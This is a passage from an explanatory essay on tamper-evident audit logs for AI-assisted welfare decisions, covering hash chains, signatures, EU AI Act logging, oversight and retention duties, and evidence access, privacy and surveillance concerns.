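h_i = H(h_{i-1}, record_i)

Here, h_i is the fingerprint of entry i, and H is the hash function. Real fingerprints are too long to calculate by hand, so suppose H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 37, adds the number in the new record, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. The chain starts from 0. The last column shows what the fingerprints would be if the first record contained 20 instead of 200.

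| Entry | Number in the record | Fingerprint | Fingerprint with 20 in entry 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manager sets the daily caseload | 200 | 99 | 20 |
| 2. Screen shows "suspend" and the number of documents on file | 12 | 39 | 45 |
| 3. Officer accepts after this many seconds | 6 | 35 | 55 |

For entry 2, for example, 37 × 99 + 12 = 3,675, which leaves a remainder of 39.

After the scandal, the manager changes the caseload from 200 to 20 so that the officer seems to have had plenty of time. Anyone who recalculates the first fingerprint now gets 20, but the log still contains 99. If the manager replaces the 99 with 20, entry 2 no longer matches, because its fingerprint should now be 45. Correcting that fingerprint causes the same mismatch in entry 3. To hide the change, the manager has to replace every later fingerprint in the log.

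This toy function is easy to cheat. Changing the caseload from 200 to 99 would go unnoticed, because both numbers leave a remainder of 99. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit fingerprints and is designed to make it infeasible to find a second record with the same fingerprint.

Even with a better hash function, someone who controls the whole log, such as the agency's IT department or the vendor, could change the caseload and recalculate the fingerprints from that point on within seconds. The resulting log would be consistent and end in 55. The agency therefore needs to send the latest fingerprint regularly to an organisation it does not control, such as a public auditor. An auditor who received 35 that evening would know that a log with 55 in its place was not the original. The auditor would learn nothing about the claimant from the fingerprint alone.

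An outside copy also reveals whether someone has cut entries off the end of the log. Checking the chain alone would miss this, because the shorter chain would still be consistent. But the copy protects only the entries made before the agency sent it. If the agency sends one copy each evening, someone could still rewrite that afternoon's entries before it goes out.

### Signatures and false entries

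The agency can use digital signatures to establish who wrote an entry, which the hash chain does not do. The officer has a secret key, which a computer uses to produce a signature for one exact record. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the record has changed. The manager would sign the caseload the same way, and the vendor would sign each software version.

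Such a signature proves that someone used the officer's key. If support staff can also use that key, the agency has recreated the problem with usernames in Horizon. Officers should keep their keys on a personal card or device, and support staff should sign with their own. A signature is also poor evidence of when it was made, because the signer's computer may have the wrong date. The auditor's copy at least shows that the entry existed by that evening.

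None of these methods makes an entry true. Suppose the benefits software wrongly logs "claimant did not return the form". The hash chain will preserve the false statement, the vendor's signature will be valid, and the auditor will hold a matching fingerprint. An investigator might even trust the statement more because of these protections. Entries should instead record what the software found, in this case "no document labelled as a medical review form", and leave the conclusion to a person who can open the file.

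A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the manager told officers in a meeting to stop opening files, the log would be intact but wouldn't contain that instruction.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 will require some of these records for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for benefits. The Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Here, the vendor would be the provider and the agency would be the deployer.

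artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* contains the basic rule on logging. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include, among other things, the people who verified a match.

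The appliedAI Institute notes that, for other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Article 12 refers to the traceability of the system's functioning, so a vendor could arguably comply without recording which documents the officer opened. A guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), lists fields that logs often contain, including a unique identifier, the user or system that logged the event, and the context. It also recommends protecting records against unauthorised changes. The guide is not binding, and the European standards on logging were still drafts when AESIA revised it in December 2025.

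Article 19 requires providers to keep automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. Six months is short for a benefits case. If the woman lost her payment in June and found a lawyer the following January, the logs might already be gone. An agency could reasonably argue that its system's purpose requires keeping the logs until the appeal deadline has passed and any appeal is over.

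The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

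Article 26 also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers much of what an officer needs before it is fair to blame them. Neither article mentions time, although a court might decide that "support" includes a manageable caseload.

The AI Act's reference to automation bias may achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and they expect the duty to be hard to enforce. A vendor could display "Beware of automation bias" on every screen, but the warning would not give an overloaded officer more time. Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, reads Articles 14 and 26 as binding developers and deployers jointly, since neither can ensure oversight alone. This reading is sensible, but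 Constantino accepts that only practice will show whether authorities adopt it.

None of these four articles applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU adopted it in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postpones the duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include benefits decisions, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. It attributes the delay mainly to late standards and late preparation by national authorities.

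Systems already in use before the new date are generally exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that installed its software in 2027 and did not significantly change its design could therefore use it for almost three years without these logging duties. The same regulation also weakened the general duty to train staff. Employers must support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

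### Who can see the evidence?

The agency has to explain the suspension, but the vendor may hold the model version, the settings and the error reports, and the vendor's own suppliers may hold the rest. According to Jankov and Piernot, it is common for an organisation to have a legal duty to explain a decision but lack the evidence to do so.

The AI Act only partly solves this problem. The 2026 amendments require a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. That agreement helps the vendor comply, but it gives the agency no direct access to the supplier's records. Both retention duties also cover only logs under an organisation's control, so they may not cover some logs held by the supplier of the underlying model. The agency should settle access in the contract before it buys the software. The contract could require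 the vendor to deliver the log continuously, announce every change of version, preserve old versions for testing, and let an independent expert examine known errors.

Claimants usually have even less. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU has not postponed this article, but it has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Because the article applies only to high-risk systems, it is unclear how much anyone can demand before December 2027.

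BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls for these explanations to include the purpose of the system and the specific personal data it used, so that people can recognise a violation of their rights. In the benefits case, this would be enough, even if the woman did not understand the model. If the agency told her that the software had searched for a document with a particular label, she could reply that she had posted the form and ask someone to look for it.

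Such an explanation wouldn't help her prove that the software made the same mistake about thousands of other people. *Dun & Bradstreet*, a commentary on the CJEU's 2025 ruling about credit checks, calls the ruling a pyrrhic victory for people who want to challenge AI decisions. The court excluded in-depth technical information from the explanations it required and introduced a burdensome procedure for weighing explanations against trade secrets and other people's privacy. An independent expert could examine the technical records confidentially and report the findings to both sides. The amended Act lets authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain documents kept under it through the market surveillance authority. That authority must request the documents from the vendor or the agency where necessary.

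Access must also include the chance to ask questions, because publishing a log does not make anyone answer for it. The woman, or someone acting for her, must be able to ask why the software searched only one folder and get an answer from somebody who knows.

### Surveillance, privacy and cost

A log of which documents officers open, and for how long, is also a detailed record of how they work. Managers could use it to find and punish the slowest officers, who may be slow because they read the files. Officers who knew this might leave documents open without reading them, which would make the log unreliable as evidence of what they had read. Constantino warns that employers can use workplace surveillance to harass or exploit staff, and that invasive monitoring affects their right to privacy.

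The agency could reduce this risk by showing managers only team-level figures. It would open an individual officer's record for an appeal, a complaint or a random quality review, and log who looked at it and why. It should also exclude reading times from performance scores. Under Article 26, employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. That would be a good time to agree on these limits. The agreement would still depend on the agency honoring it, so the officers' representatives should be able to inspect the access log.

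Claimants have a stronger privacy objection, since the log could become a second copy of their medical files. AESIA recommends deleting records securely once the retention period ends, but deleting an entry from a simple hash chain makes it impossible to check the next fingerprint. The agency can avoid this by storing the records separately and putting only their fingerprints in the chain. It can then delete a medical record without breaking the chain.

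Someone might still work out the contents of a short record by calculating the fingerprint of every common diagnosis and looking for a match. The agency should therefore add a long random number to each record before calculating its fingerprint, and delete the number when it deletes the record.

Storing an audit trail will probably cost less than protecting it from theft and paying people to search it. If each case needs a 200-kilobyte image of the screen, an officer who handles two hundred cases a day produces 40 megabytes daily, or about 9 gigabytes in a year of 230 working days. Five hundred officers would produce around 4.6 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Detailed logs of AI reasoning add more. The system built by Bao and colleagues answered an average of 233 questions per case, which would mean 46,600 a day for one officer. The agency could keep full records for suspensions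 and shorter ones for payments that continue, but it would need full records for a random sample of continued payments to find the cases its software missed.

### Whose conduct does the log expose?

An agency could disclose only the entries that help its case. It might show the woman's lawyer that the officer accepted after six seconds, but leave out that the manager had raised the caseload the week before. To guard against this, the agency can give the lawyer the fingerprints of all entries for that month, each with a general label such as "caseload change" or "software update", while keeping other claimants' records private. The lawyer can check the list against the auditor's separately stored copy and ask for the relevant entries. If the agency refuses, a court will at least know that they exist.

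Even a fully disclosed log can be unfair if it covers only the most junior person, as the video in Tempe did. An agency that times its officers to the second but doesn't record how its managers set the caseload is collecting evidence against its officers, even if nobody intends that.

The log should therefore include managers' choices of caseloads, deadlines, alert thresholds and penalties for rejecting recommendations. Managers would sign each change and note what they had been told about its likely effects. For example, the log might show that a manager raised the daily caseload from 96 to 200 on 2 June, after receiving a test report that opening a full file took five minutes. Since an officer could open only 96 full files in an eight-hour day at that rate, the entry would make the officer's six seconds look much less like carelessness.

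The agency could also bar itself from using an officer's entries in a disciplinary case unless it discloses the management entries for the same period. Managers might respond by recording a modest target while privately rewarding officers who exceed it. To make this harder, the software should count the cases each officer handles, so that an investigator can compare the actual caseload with the recorded target.
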